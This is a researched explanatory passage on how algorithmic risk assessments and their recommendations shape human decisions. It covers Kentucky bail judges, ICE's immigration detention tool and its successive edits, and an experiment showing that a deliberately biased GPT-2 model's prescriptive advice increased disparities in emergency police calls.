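Both estimates could still be too high, because the law required officers and judges to discuss risk levels. If some judges had never asked about the level before June 2011, they would have heard "moderate" for the first time along with the recommendation, and would have been responding partly to the prediction. Court records do not show what officers and judges discussed on the telephone.

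Albright estimated how often judges had used the levels by comparing defendants on either side of the cutoff between low and moderate risk. Both groups received the same lenient recommendation after the law and none before it, so a jump in leniency at the cutoff should come from the label alone.

| Line on the risk scale | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
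| Between moderate and high (13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate (5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

After the law required every judge to hear the label, its effect at the lower cutoff was 9.9 points. Before the law, the effect was 7.9 points, or 80% as large. If the judges who ignored the labels would have responded to them as the others did, judges were already using the labels in about 80% of cases before the law.

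The 80% figure puts limits on the effect of the recommendation. Call that effect *R*, and let *L* be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The law brought in the whole of *R* but only the missing fifth of *L*, so:

*R* + 0.2 × *L* = 6.2 points

If the label made no difference at the upper line, *L* is zero and *R* is the full 6.2 points. *L* is largest if the label caused the entire 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. Because that gap reflected only 80% use, *L* would then be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. A fifth of 8.1 is 1.6, which leaves 4.6 points for *R*. The recommendation therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points in marginal cases, or 30 to 40% of the 16% starting rate.

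The uncertainty is wider than this range because the calculation treats each estimated gap as exact, even though the figures from before the law come from few cases. The calculation also assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both lines.

Albright's other check is simpler. It looks at the roughly 7% of cases that involved a misdemeanour charge and a defendant with a score of 0, who had no convictions, no pending case and no missed court dates. A judge can see without being told that such a person is low risk, so the label should add almost nothing. Lenient bail in these cases nevertheless rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which is probably the most convincing result in the study.

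In Kentucky, an elected legislature had issued the advice, and judges who departed from it had to give a reason. Giving a reason took far less effort than typing the justification in the Polish profiling system, but some judges may have followed the advice to avoid doing so. The estimates therefore do not show what effect a recommendation would have without a law behind it, and the same advice from a software supplier might have had less effect.

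### Sharing the blame

Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendations affected judges' decisions by changing the consequences a judge would face for a mistake. If the recommendations had affected judges only by informing them, they should have changed very little, because a judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing more from hearing that the law recommended leniency at that level.

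In her model, the costs are damage to the judge's reputation. A judge who releases someone without money bail risks a visible mistake, because the defendant may fail to appear or commit another offence. Jailing someone who would have behaved perfectly well is also a mistake, but nobody can observe it. Detention still carries some cost for the judge, and money bail leads to detention only when the defendant does not pay. The judge compares the two expected costs and demands money when:

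probability of misconduct × cost of misconduct to the judge > probability of detention × cost of detention to the judge

When the recommendation is to release a defendant, the judge faces less blame for any misconduct that follows. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

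The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Kentucky. A judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and would lose 100 units of reputation in the resulting scandal. The expected loss from leniency is therefore 20. Money bail would lead to detention half the time, and the judge loses 30 units when a defendant is detained, so its expected loss is 15 and the judge demands money. Now suppose a law recommends leniency, and the judge expects to take only 60% of the blame if something goes wrong. The expected loss from leniency falls to 12, below the 15 for money bail, so the judge releases the defendant even though the risk of misconduct is still 20%.

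With these numbers, the judge used to require money bail from anyone whose risk was above 15% and now requires it only above 25%. The recommendation therefore changes the outcome only for defendants whose risk is between 15% and 25%.

Albright offers some supporting anecdotes. New York judges have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail killed someone, people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. The model also implies that detention should rise if an agency withdraws a recommendation to release, as the US immigration authorities later did.

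The bail data are consistent with shared blame but do not prove it. Judges may instead have changed their decisions because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because a recommended option is the easiest to choose in a call lasting a few minutes. Any of these explanations would produce more lenient decisions in the cases the law covered and no change in the rest.

### Whether the public blames judges less

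Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether following an algorithm protects a judge from blame. Americans read about a judge who granted probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another drunken crash and killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed a recommendation of probation or rejected a recommendation of prison. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10.

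The first study combined two representative samples, one of 923 people and one of 1,842. Respondents blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about 9% of the scale, and about 6% more for rejecting it. The source of the advice made no significant difference. Respondents held the algorithm responsible for bad advice but did not blame the judge any less as a result.

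A second study, with 1,423 people, repeated the three main versions and found no significant difference in blame between any of them. But when the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted experts least. Some respondents also seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had abdicated responsibility, and so blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this last finding because it was not very robust statistically.

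These results weaken the idea that judges are actually safer when they follow advice, but they do not rule out Albright's mechanism. Her model depends on what judges expect to happen to them, and judges may be wrong about the public. They may also worry less about the average citizen than about a newspaper or a rival at the next election. In the experiment, computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed the algorithm, whereas a Kentucky judge could point to a law.

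Some evidence suggests that public scrutiny affects how judges treat recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before a vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal. Misconduct rates changed little, so following the recommendations more often did not noticeably improve decisions. The judges may have feared being blamed for overruling a warning, or they may simply have wanted to look tough before an election.

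### When advice has too much influence

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses a closely related problem mathematically. In its model, a decision-maker faces an extra penalty for a mistake made while going against advice, rather than a smaller penalty for a mistake made while following it, as in Albright's account. The extra penalty might be an audit, a public outcry or just stronger regret.

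Their decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as release. Let *a* be the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *b* the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend. A judge who wants to keep expected costs as low as possible should jail the defendant when the probability of trouble is greater than:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

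Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, so the judge should jail anyone whose risk is above 25%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge expects an additional penalty of 2 if a release against that advice goes wrong. The judge's loss from a bad release rises from 3 to 5, and the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. The judge will then jail a defendant whose risk they put at 20% after considering both the recommendation and the defendant's answers in court, even though release is the better decision by the judge's own assessment.

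The judge's own knowledge of the case is then wasted. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this can make a recommendation worse than no advice, even when the algorithm contains useful information. The distortion is greatest in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure of the outcome has no reason to fear a penalty for being wrong.

They consider three ways to reduce the problem. The designer can issue the more intimidating recommendation less often, for example by advising jail only at a higher level of risk. The system can give a third, neutral output, meaning "don't know", when its prediction doesn't clearly favor either action. Or, if judges treat a high score as an instruction, the system can withhold the score in borderline cases. Withholding a score would only harm a judge who felt no pressure from scores, but for a judge who does feel pressure, the greater freedom can be worth more than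 the lost information. They prove that, with a neutral option that carries no penalty, a designer can always find a set of recommendations that does at least as well as either the person or the machine alone.

Kentucky's law also gave no recommendation in some cases, but these were at the top of the risk scale, where the system rated trouble most likely. McLaughlin and Spiess would instead withhold recommendations in the middle of the scale, because they have a different aim. Their main model assumes that the designer and the judge agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, so any extra influence from the advice makes decisions worse. Kentucky's legislators did not share their judges' priorities and wanted fewer people to face money bail, so advice that pulled judges towards leniency served their purpose. Whether a judge follows advice too much therefore depends partly on whether the judge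 or the legislature should decide how much risk the public ought to bear.

### The case against overrides

Losing a judge's own assessment matters only if that assessment is worth having. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that the assessments of most judges in one large mid-Atlantic city were not worth having. The city was among the first places in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk assessment, and its system recommends either release or detention. Judges responded to the recommendations but often overrode them, releasing some defendants the system recommended detaining and detaining others it recommended releasing.

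The researchers held the release rate constant to separate a judge's skill from leniency. For example, they would compare a judge who releases 70 of every 100 defendants with an algorithm that releases the 70 with the lowest risk scores. The judge's overrides improve accuracy if fewer of the released defendants miss court or get arrested again under the judge's choices than under the algorithm's.

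The algorithm's choices are hard to evaluate because judges detained some of the defendants it would have released, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved. Cases were assigned to judges nearly at random, so lenient judges released the kinds of defendants whom strict judges detained. The researchers extrapolated from the behaviour of those released to estimate how the others would have behaved. Several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

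90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the usual rate. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, and they overrode the system about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed from the weaker judges in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious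 violent offence while on release, they were more likely to detain people who were plainly low risk.

This is strong evidence against giving every judge the same freedom to override. It does not justify abolishing overrides, because that would also stop the judges who improve on the algorithm. Finding those judges takes years of outcome data, since their age, experience and number of overrides do not identify them. The result may also not apply to other kinds of decision. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is reasonable to score them on how well they predict it. There is no such single measure of success for a caseworker who must weigh hardship, fairness and the reasons for a missed deadline.

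### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found weaker effects than Kentucky's law produced, and its results were less favourable to the algorithm. The trial randomly varied whether the judge in a case received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for nine risk factors and is used in more than 40 US counties. At a first court appearance, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to impose cash bail.

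*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports from preliminary data that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at all risk levels and stricter for men it rated as risky. This appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes, with no substantial effect on racial differences. The analysis also suggests that the PSA's recommendations may be harsher than necessary, unless a community considers missed hearings and new offences very harmful.

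A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the PSA did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, with or without its help. This can be consistent with the finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm, because a system can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The two studies covered different places and tools, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues tested the ranking by letting the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. The Dane County analysis tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including its threshold for cash bail.

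Dane County's results are more typical than Kentucky's. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's law probably had a larger effect because it differed greatly from what judges had been doing, while advice that mostly matches judges' habits can change few decisions.

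### How long the effect lasted

In the first months after risk assessment became mandatory in Kentucky, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the tools clearly recommended less incarceration for many defendants. Judges also varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools' advice.

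A lenient bail decision does not always change whether a defendant is in jail. Some defendants would have paid the money and gone home anyway. Others would have been released a day later, because Kentucky judges can reconsider bail if a defendant has not paid within 24 hours. In its analysis of a more recent PSA trial in Utah, *Triage Score* (2026) points out that some defendants stay in jail whatever the judge decides. The arrest may, for instance, break the terms of their release in another case.

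Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the 2011 law, found that judges markedly changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Albright's main estimate is an average over the two years after the law took effect, so it can hide a decline during that period.

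The theory of shared blame does not easily explain the decline. The recommendation remained in force, so judges could still have cited it after a release went wrong, and their incentive to be lenient should have lasted. Perhaps judges discovered that the law protected them less than they had hoped, which would fit the survey experiments on blame. Or perhaps the recommendation mattered most while it was new, and after some months judges came to treat it as a routine part of the officer's phone call.

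## The US immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

Kentucky's legislature changed bail decisions by adding a recommendation to release people. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports people who have no right to stay in the country, later removed the release recommendation from its own software. Until 5 June 2017, the software could recommend release for some of the people in ICE custody. After that, the share of people released fell by about half.

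ICE first tried the software, called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had introduced it nationwide by the end of January 2013. Immigration detention is civil, so its lawful purposes are to stop people from absconding or endangering others, not to punish them. Congress requires detention for some groups, including people with certain criminal convictions. For others, ICE can detain them, set a bond (a deposit that buys release) of at least $1,500, or release them without payment. Regulations require ICE to consider each of these cases individually. According to Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, the Obama administration wanted the tool to nudge officers towards less punitive decisions.

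### How the tool scored danger and flight risk

*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) gives the fullest account of the scoring. ICE's parent department first told Evans and Koulish that it had no records describing the method. They sued and eventually received the scoring rules, training materials and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. They also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors, but nothing they received showed where the factors came from.

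The RCA added up points under rules that people had written. An officer first recorded any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the software checked whether the law required detention. It then rated the person low, medium or high for danger to the public and, separately, for flight risk.

The danger score came mostly from criminal records. The charge that had brought the person to ICE's attention added 2 to 7 points, depending on its severity. A drunk-driving charge added 7 points even without a conviction, as many as a charge of intentional homicide. Older convictions generally counted for less than recent ones, and suspected gang membership added 7 points. In the first version, a total of 0 to 4 meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

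The flight score came mainly from an interview, and ties to the United States lowered it. Living with close family took off one point, six months at the same address took off another, and a spouse or child with US citizenship took off two. A person with all of these ties scored −4, which was still medium risk because low risk required −5 or lower. Having a lawyer would have lowered the score to −5.

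### From the officer to the supervisor

The software combined the two ratings into one of four outputs: release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which made no recommendation. The officer then agreed or disagreed, and a supervisor made the final decision. Supervisors had to type a justification if they overrode a recommendation, but not if the output was "supervisor to determine". Their screen showed the ratings and the recommendation, and viewing the factors behind them was optional.

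Early figures show that supervisors used their discretion mostly to detain people. Within a month of the national rollout, the tool was recommending detention without bond in 47% of cases, but supervisors were ordering it in 76%. The tool recommended bond in 33% of cases, and supervisors set it in 15%. Supervisors also released more people than the tool recommended, 10% against 0.8%, since it had left a fifth of all cases for them to decide.

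A person whose detention was not mandatory could ask an immigration judge to review it, but getting a hearing could take weeks. Neither the judge nor the detainee saw the tool's output.

### How bond disappeared

By February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of recommendations. Some field offices, for example, never offered bond to people with a drunk-driving record, whatever the tool recommended. ICE changed the scoring in January 2014 rather than telling those offices to follow the tool. In a memo, it told field offices that it expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations."

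Drug possession, other than of marijuana, now counted for four points instead of two, and the upper limit for low danger fell from four points to three. In 2013 the tool would have rated someone with strong family ties who came to ICE's attention through a single possession charge low on both scales, and recommended release. From January 2014 it rated the same person a medium danger and left the decision to the supervisor. A supervisor who chose detention no longer had to justify it, and the case no longer counted as an override.

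The table shows what the tool recommended for each pair of ratings when detention was not mandatory and the person had no special vulnerability or earlier removal order.

| Danger / flight risk | 2012–2013 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low / medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low / high | Detain, bond possible | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
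| Medium / low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium / medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, no bond |
| Medium / high | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond |
| High / low | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond |
| High / medium | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |
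| High / high | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |

Although the 2014 edit was harsher for some people, it gave family ties more weight and led the tool to recommend release for more people with no criminal record. The February 2015 edit instead came from President Obama's new enforcement priorities, which included people who had arrived recently. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to the flight score, and nine points were enough for a high rating. The tool stopped counting many of the older signs of flight risk, such as having absconded before. Evans and Koulish argue that the score now measured the administration's priorities, although supervisors still saw it labelled as risk.

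The same edit removed bond from the recommendations. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a statement for a federal court case, traced the effect in ICE's New York office. The tool recommended bond in about 21% of cases there until 13 February 2015, and never after that. Supervisors could still set bond, but they went from setting it in 559 of 3,920 cases in 2014 to one of 1,524 in 2016. The new priorities also changed which people ICE arrested, but that can hardly explain so large a drop.

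### The edit of 5 June 2017

In February 2017, a month after the Trump administration took office, the homeland security secretary told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. The tool last recommended release on 5 June. After that, it could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor.

The tool continued to rate some people as low risk. In 2018 it gave 163 people in New York the lowest rating for both danger and flight risk. It referred 144 of them to a supervisor and recommended detention for the other 19. ICE detained 158 of the 163 without bond.

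The edit therefore changed policy. If new evidence had shown that people with low ratings often absconded, ICE could have corrected the prediction. Instead, it changed the recommendation attached to a low rating. The statute still allowed release and the regulations still required an individual decision, so neither Congress nor the public had a new rule to debate. The 2014 and 2015 edits also included policy decisions, but these were harder to see because they were partly in the point values.

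### Releases before and after the edit

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measures the effect of the June edit using a regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump in outcomes on the date of a change. The new administration's enforcement policy had been in force for months, so any gradual effect should appear as a trend on both sides of 5 June. A jump on that date points to something that changed that day.

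Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The tool recommended detention much more often than before, in more than nine in ten cases, but officers were only slightly more likely to override that recommendation. Supervisors offset some of these overrides, as they became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release against the tool's advice.

Removing the release recommendation had a large effect even though staff had been overriding it well over half the time. This is because they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people and staff agree in 40 cases. If it recommends detention for the same 100 people, staff might release one or two.

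Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges follow a tool's advice to detain almost every time, and suggests that judges may be more willing to override it because, unlike ICE officers, they do not answer to a supervisor. The study also cites research by Mummolo on New York police, who made fewer street stops once each stop required more paperwork. ICE staff similarly had to explain any decision to release someone against the tool's advice.

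The study's main limitation is that ICE changed several parts of the tool at once. Besides removing the release recommendation, ICE altered the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. An officer might have detained someone because the tool no longer recommended release, or because it now showed a higher flight risk. Hausman could not separate these effects, so the estimate covers all the changes together. The Kentucky estimates came closer to isolating the effect of the recommendation.

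Staff in New York had also become stricter before the edit. According to calculations from the tables in Hausman's court declaration, ICE released 42% of people with the lowest ratings in 2016. From January to 5 June 2017 it released 31 out of 155, or 20%, although the tool recommended release for 148 of the 155. In the rest of the year it released 2 out of 89, or 2%. More than half of the fall in New York's release rate therefore came while the tool was still recommending release, so the edit cannot account for the whole decline. This is consistent with the national study, which measures only the jump in June.

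### How officers' dissent shaped the tool

Koulish, Evans and Calvo had found in earlier records that ICE staff and the tool influenced each other, and the early months of 2017 fit that pattern. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo examined assessments made between 2012 and 2016 under 19 successive versions of the tool, and compared how often officers disagreed with its low-danger and high-danger ratings. Under the version used after the 2012 election, officers disagreed with 32.6% of low-danger ratings and 17.8% of high-danger ratings. By 2016, they disagreed with 20.3% of low-danger ratings but only 1.7% of high-danger ratings.

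Officers' dissent also rose and fell while the tool's scoring stayed the same. Their overall dissent rate roughly tripled as the 2016 election approached, from about 4% to almost 14%. On 26 September their union announced that it was endorsing Donald Trump. Over the 44 days around that date, officers dissented in 26% of low-danger cases, but in 43.5% on the day after the announcement and 53.1% the day after that. The people they assessed are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in two days. Some of the dissent was probably a protest against the administration's policy, and so a poor guide to whether the tool was wrong.

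But ICE treated it as a guide. According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021), headquarters used the rate of dissent as a core measure of how well the tool worked, and changed the scoring to match officers' preferences. A falling override rate is therefore hard to interpret, because a decision to detain that had once counted as disagreement now counted as agreement. In Poland, by comparison, some caseworkers avoided overrides by changing the answers they entered. ICE officers also adapted to the tool. Their dissent fell from 30% to a little over 15% within about a year under a single version, so changes to the scoring do not explain all of the convergence.

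The evidence that dissent caused an edit is strongest for January 2014, because the memo listed reducing overrides as an aim, and weaker for 2017. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) found that the override rate in New York for people rated a low danger rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped as soon as the June edit removed the recommendation that staff had been rejecting. They interpret this as officers training the algorithm. The order of events fits that interpretation, but it would look the same if officers and headquarters were both carrying out the new administration's policy, the officers by overriding the tool and headquarters by editing it.

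### Whether officers always made the final decision

ICE could argue that the software did not detain anyone, because a supervisor approved every decision. Its guidance supported that view from the start. A 2012 document for staff, which Evans and Koulish quote, said that the tool "does not replace local bond guidance and discretion."

The reply is correct about formal authority, since supervisors had the same power to release people on 6 June 2017 as on 4 June. But releases fell by about half after the tool was edited, and the edit should have made no difference if supervisors had been deciding independently of the tool. The people who chose its possible outputs therefore had a large share of the discretion, even though they never saw a case.

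The reply is stronger for people the tool referred to a supervisor. In New York, from January 2018 to September 2019, it referred 206 of the 233 people with the lowest ratings. ICE released only seven of the 233 and set bond for one, so supervisors must have ordered detention without bond for at least 198 of the 206. The supervisors cannot say they were only following the software, because it had not recommended detention for any of these people, and a supervisor could have released them without typing a justification. The supervisors may have been following the administration's policy, or they may have been reluctant to release people without a recommendation to point to if something went wrong. These records end in September 2019, so they don't cover ICE's use of the tool under the detention policies of 2025 and 2026.

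Discretion moved several times over these years. In 2013 it lay largely with supervisors and the customs of their local offices. In 2014 headquarters wrote some of those customs into the tool's scoring, applying them nationwide. The 2015 and 2017 edits carried out the policies of two presidents. Front-line officers could still propose release, but after June 2017 they had to do so without the tool recommending it, and their supervisors were more likely to refuse. Immigration judges could still order release, but only for people who got a hearing, and a judge would not have known that ICE's software had rated the person low risk.

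## An experiment on the wording of AI advice in mental health emergencies

ICE changed its tool's recommendations and risk scores at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. An experiment can keep a system's assessment of a case the same and change only how the screen presents it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) did this with advice on whether to send the police to someone in a mental health crisis. People followed a racially biased system when it recommended an action, but not when it only flagged a risk. This early result came from a language model that is now long out of date, and later experiments support only part of it.

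### The eight calls

The experiment ran online between May and December 2021. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians through hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. A wrong choice could be serious, since a violent man might injure a medical crew, and police might endanger a man who was not violent.

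Participants read the same stories, but the researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

A baseline group decided without advice. Everyone else saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. The researchers made one version biased by training it further on only 2,000 short example sentences, and it then suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The unbiased version suggested calling the police equally often for all groups. Participants did not know which version they had, or that the advice could be biased, according to Nadis (2022), in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*.

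Half of the advised groups saw prescriptive advice, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other half saw descriptive advice, with the flag "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence" if the model would have recommended the police, and no flag if it would have recommended medical help. The instructions linked calling the police to a risk of violence, so a flag implied the same choice as a recommendation to call the police.

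### What the odds ratios show

Adam and colleagues reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 30% chance means odds of 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Each ratio in the table is the odds that participants called the police for an African-American man divided by the odds for a Caucasian man, or the odds for a Muslim man divided by the odds for a man whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police for the African-American or Muslim man.

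| Advice | Clinicians / non-experts in group | African-American men: clinicians / non-experts | Muslim men: clinicians / non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 / 108 | 0.84 / 1.10 | 0.85 / 0.73 |
| Prescriptive, unbiased | 87 / 114 | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 1.07 |
| Prescriptive, biased | 90 / 103 | 1.54 / 1.55 | 1.49 / 1.72 |
| Descriptive, unbiased | 80 / 94 | 0.99 / 1.14 | 1.01 / 0.78 |
| Descriptive, biased | 79 / 97 | 1.12 / 1.02 | 0.79 / 0.83 |

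Only the four ratios for biased prescriptive advice differ significantly from 1. Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a measurable bias. Medical training did not visibly protect clinicians from the biased recommendations.

An odds ratio of 1.54 raises the probability of a call to the police by an amount that depends on the starting rate, not by a fixed 54%. Suppose a clinician would call the police for a Caucasian man 30% of the time (an assumed rate, not one from the study). The odds are then 0.43, and multiplying by 1.54 gives 0.66, which is a probability of 0.66 ÷ 1.66, or 40%, for an African-American man. The clinician would therefore call the police for ten more men in every 100 if the men were African-American. With a starting rate of 10%, the same ratio would raise the probability only to about 15%.

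The researchers also measured adherence by comparing participants' odds of calling the police when the model suggested it with their odds when it did not.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive, unbiased | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Prescriptive, biased | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Descriptive, unbiased | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Descriptive, biased | 0.87 | 0.99 |

At the same assumed starting rate of 30%, a biased recommendation to call the police would raise a clinician's probability of doing so to 55% and a non-expert's to 62%. Flags from the biased model had no detectable effect on either group.

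### Weak points in the comparison

Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately and found a significant disparity under one wording but not the other. This does not establish that the wordings had different effects, because one estimate can fall just inside the limit for significance and another just outside it. For clinicians who saw biased recommendations, the lower ends of the confidence intervals were 1.06 and 1.01, so those results were only just significant.

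The two wordings can be compared with a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. The biased model's recommendations influenced people far more than its flags did, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on disparities is less certain. For Muslim men, the difference between the wordings is probably real among both clinicians and non-experts. For African-American men, the clinicians' ratios were 1.54 and 1.12, and a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the wording made no difference. With only 79 to 114 people in each group, the experiment was too small to settle this.

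The finding that participants were unbiased without advice also calls for caution. The summaries stated race outright and mentioned religion in phrases such as "as he is a practicing Muslim". The researchers acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have triggered a prejudice that these words did not. Participants may also have guessed what the study was about and answered more carefully. Adam told Nadis that the result "doesn't mean that humans are not biased".

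Participants in the experiment faced no consequences for their decisions. A real dispatcher may have seconds to choose and may have to explain to a supervisor why an unprotected crew went to a call the software had flagged. Pressure to avoid blame could lead dispatchers to treat a flag much more like an instruction. The researchers also had problems with online recruitment and had to remove 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts, several times the number of people they kept.

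### How weaker wording affects good advice

The flags may have protected participants from biased advice mainly because they had little influence overall. Non-experts did not respond significantly to the unbiased model's flags either. Clinicians did, but their adherence ratio was 1.57, compared with 2.74 for the same model's recommendations. An agency that switches from recommendations to flags may therefore lose much of the benefit of good advice.

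Clinicians followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones. The biased model called for the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found this unreasonable. That explanation is simpler than another possibility, that flags let clinicians tell good advice from bad.

Better judgement and greater reluctance can look alike in adherence figures. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment that compares AI recommendations with ways of exploring the evidence without one, uses two measures that separate them. Let *H* be the share of violent calls to which a person sends the police, and *F* the share of harmless calls to which the same person sends them. The function *Z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve:

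sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well a person tells violent calls from harmless ones, and the criterion measures how reluctant they are to send the police. For example, someone who follows recommendations might send the police to 80% of violent calls and 40% of harmless ones. With flags, the same person might send them to 60% and 20%. Sensitivity is about 1.1 in both cases, so the person is no better at recognising violence. Fewer harmless men face the police, but more crews meet a violent patient without police support. Adam and colleagues did not score decisions as right or wrong, so their results cannot show whether the flags improved anyone's judgement.

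### Value judgements behind a flag

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues on philosophical grounds against treating descriptive advice as neutral. In Zeiser's account, a decision is a person's own when it reflects their value judgements. A recruiter who follows a ranking without knowing how it weighs experience against a commitment to diversity makes a decision that is partly someone else's, even if nothing goes wrong. A recommendation clearly has this effect, because it is based on a particular aim and a way of weighing the drawbacks.

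Descriptions depend on value judgements too. Someone has to decide what the system should detect, which data to collect and what standard of fairness to apply. On the hotline, "risk of violence" could mean that a man might shout, threaten someone or attack them. The designer must also set the threshold for showing a flag. A dispatcher who reads the flag as a plain fact accepts these choices without being aware of them.

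Flags still differ from recommendations despite this objection. Zeiser accepts that descriptive systems avoid many of the obvious problems and that people have to rely on others' evidence. A doctor who reads that a mole may be cancerous still has to choose whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone, and the patient's wishes can affect that choice. Ownership of a decision is therefore a matter of degree, and Zeiser would strengthen it by letting users see and, where possible, adjust the values in a system. On the hotline, a flag that quoted the threat the caller had reported would give the dispatcher something to check, while "risk of violence" gives only the designer's conclusion.

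### Error rates and risk labels

People can make different choices when the same facts are described differently. Physicians, for instance, are more likely to choose surgery when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether the same applies to descriptions of an AI system's reliability. They asked 175 students to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of dark and light cells, with help from a simulated AI that always gave the wrong answer for one type of sample. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

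While they had the AI's help, the students made errors on 13%, 20% and 29% of the misleading samples respectively. The only significant difference was in the later trials, between the "20% wrong" group and the group without information. The experiment therefore supports telling people about errors, but it does not establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

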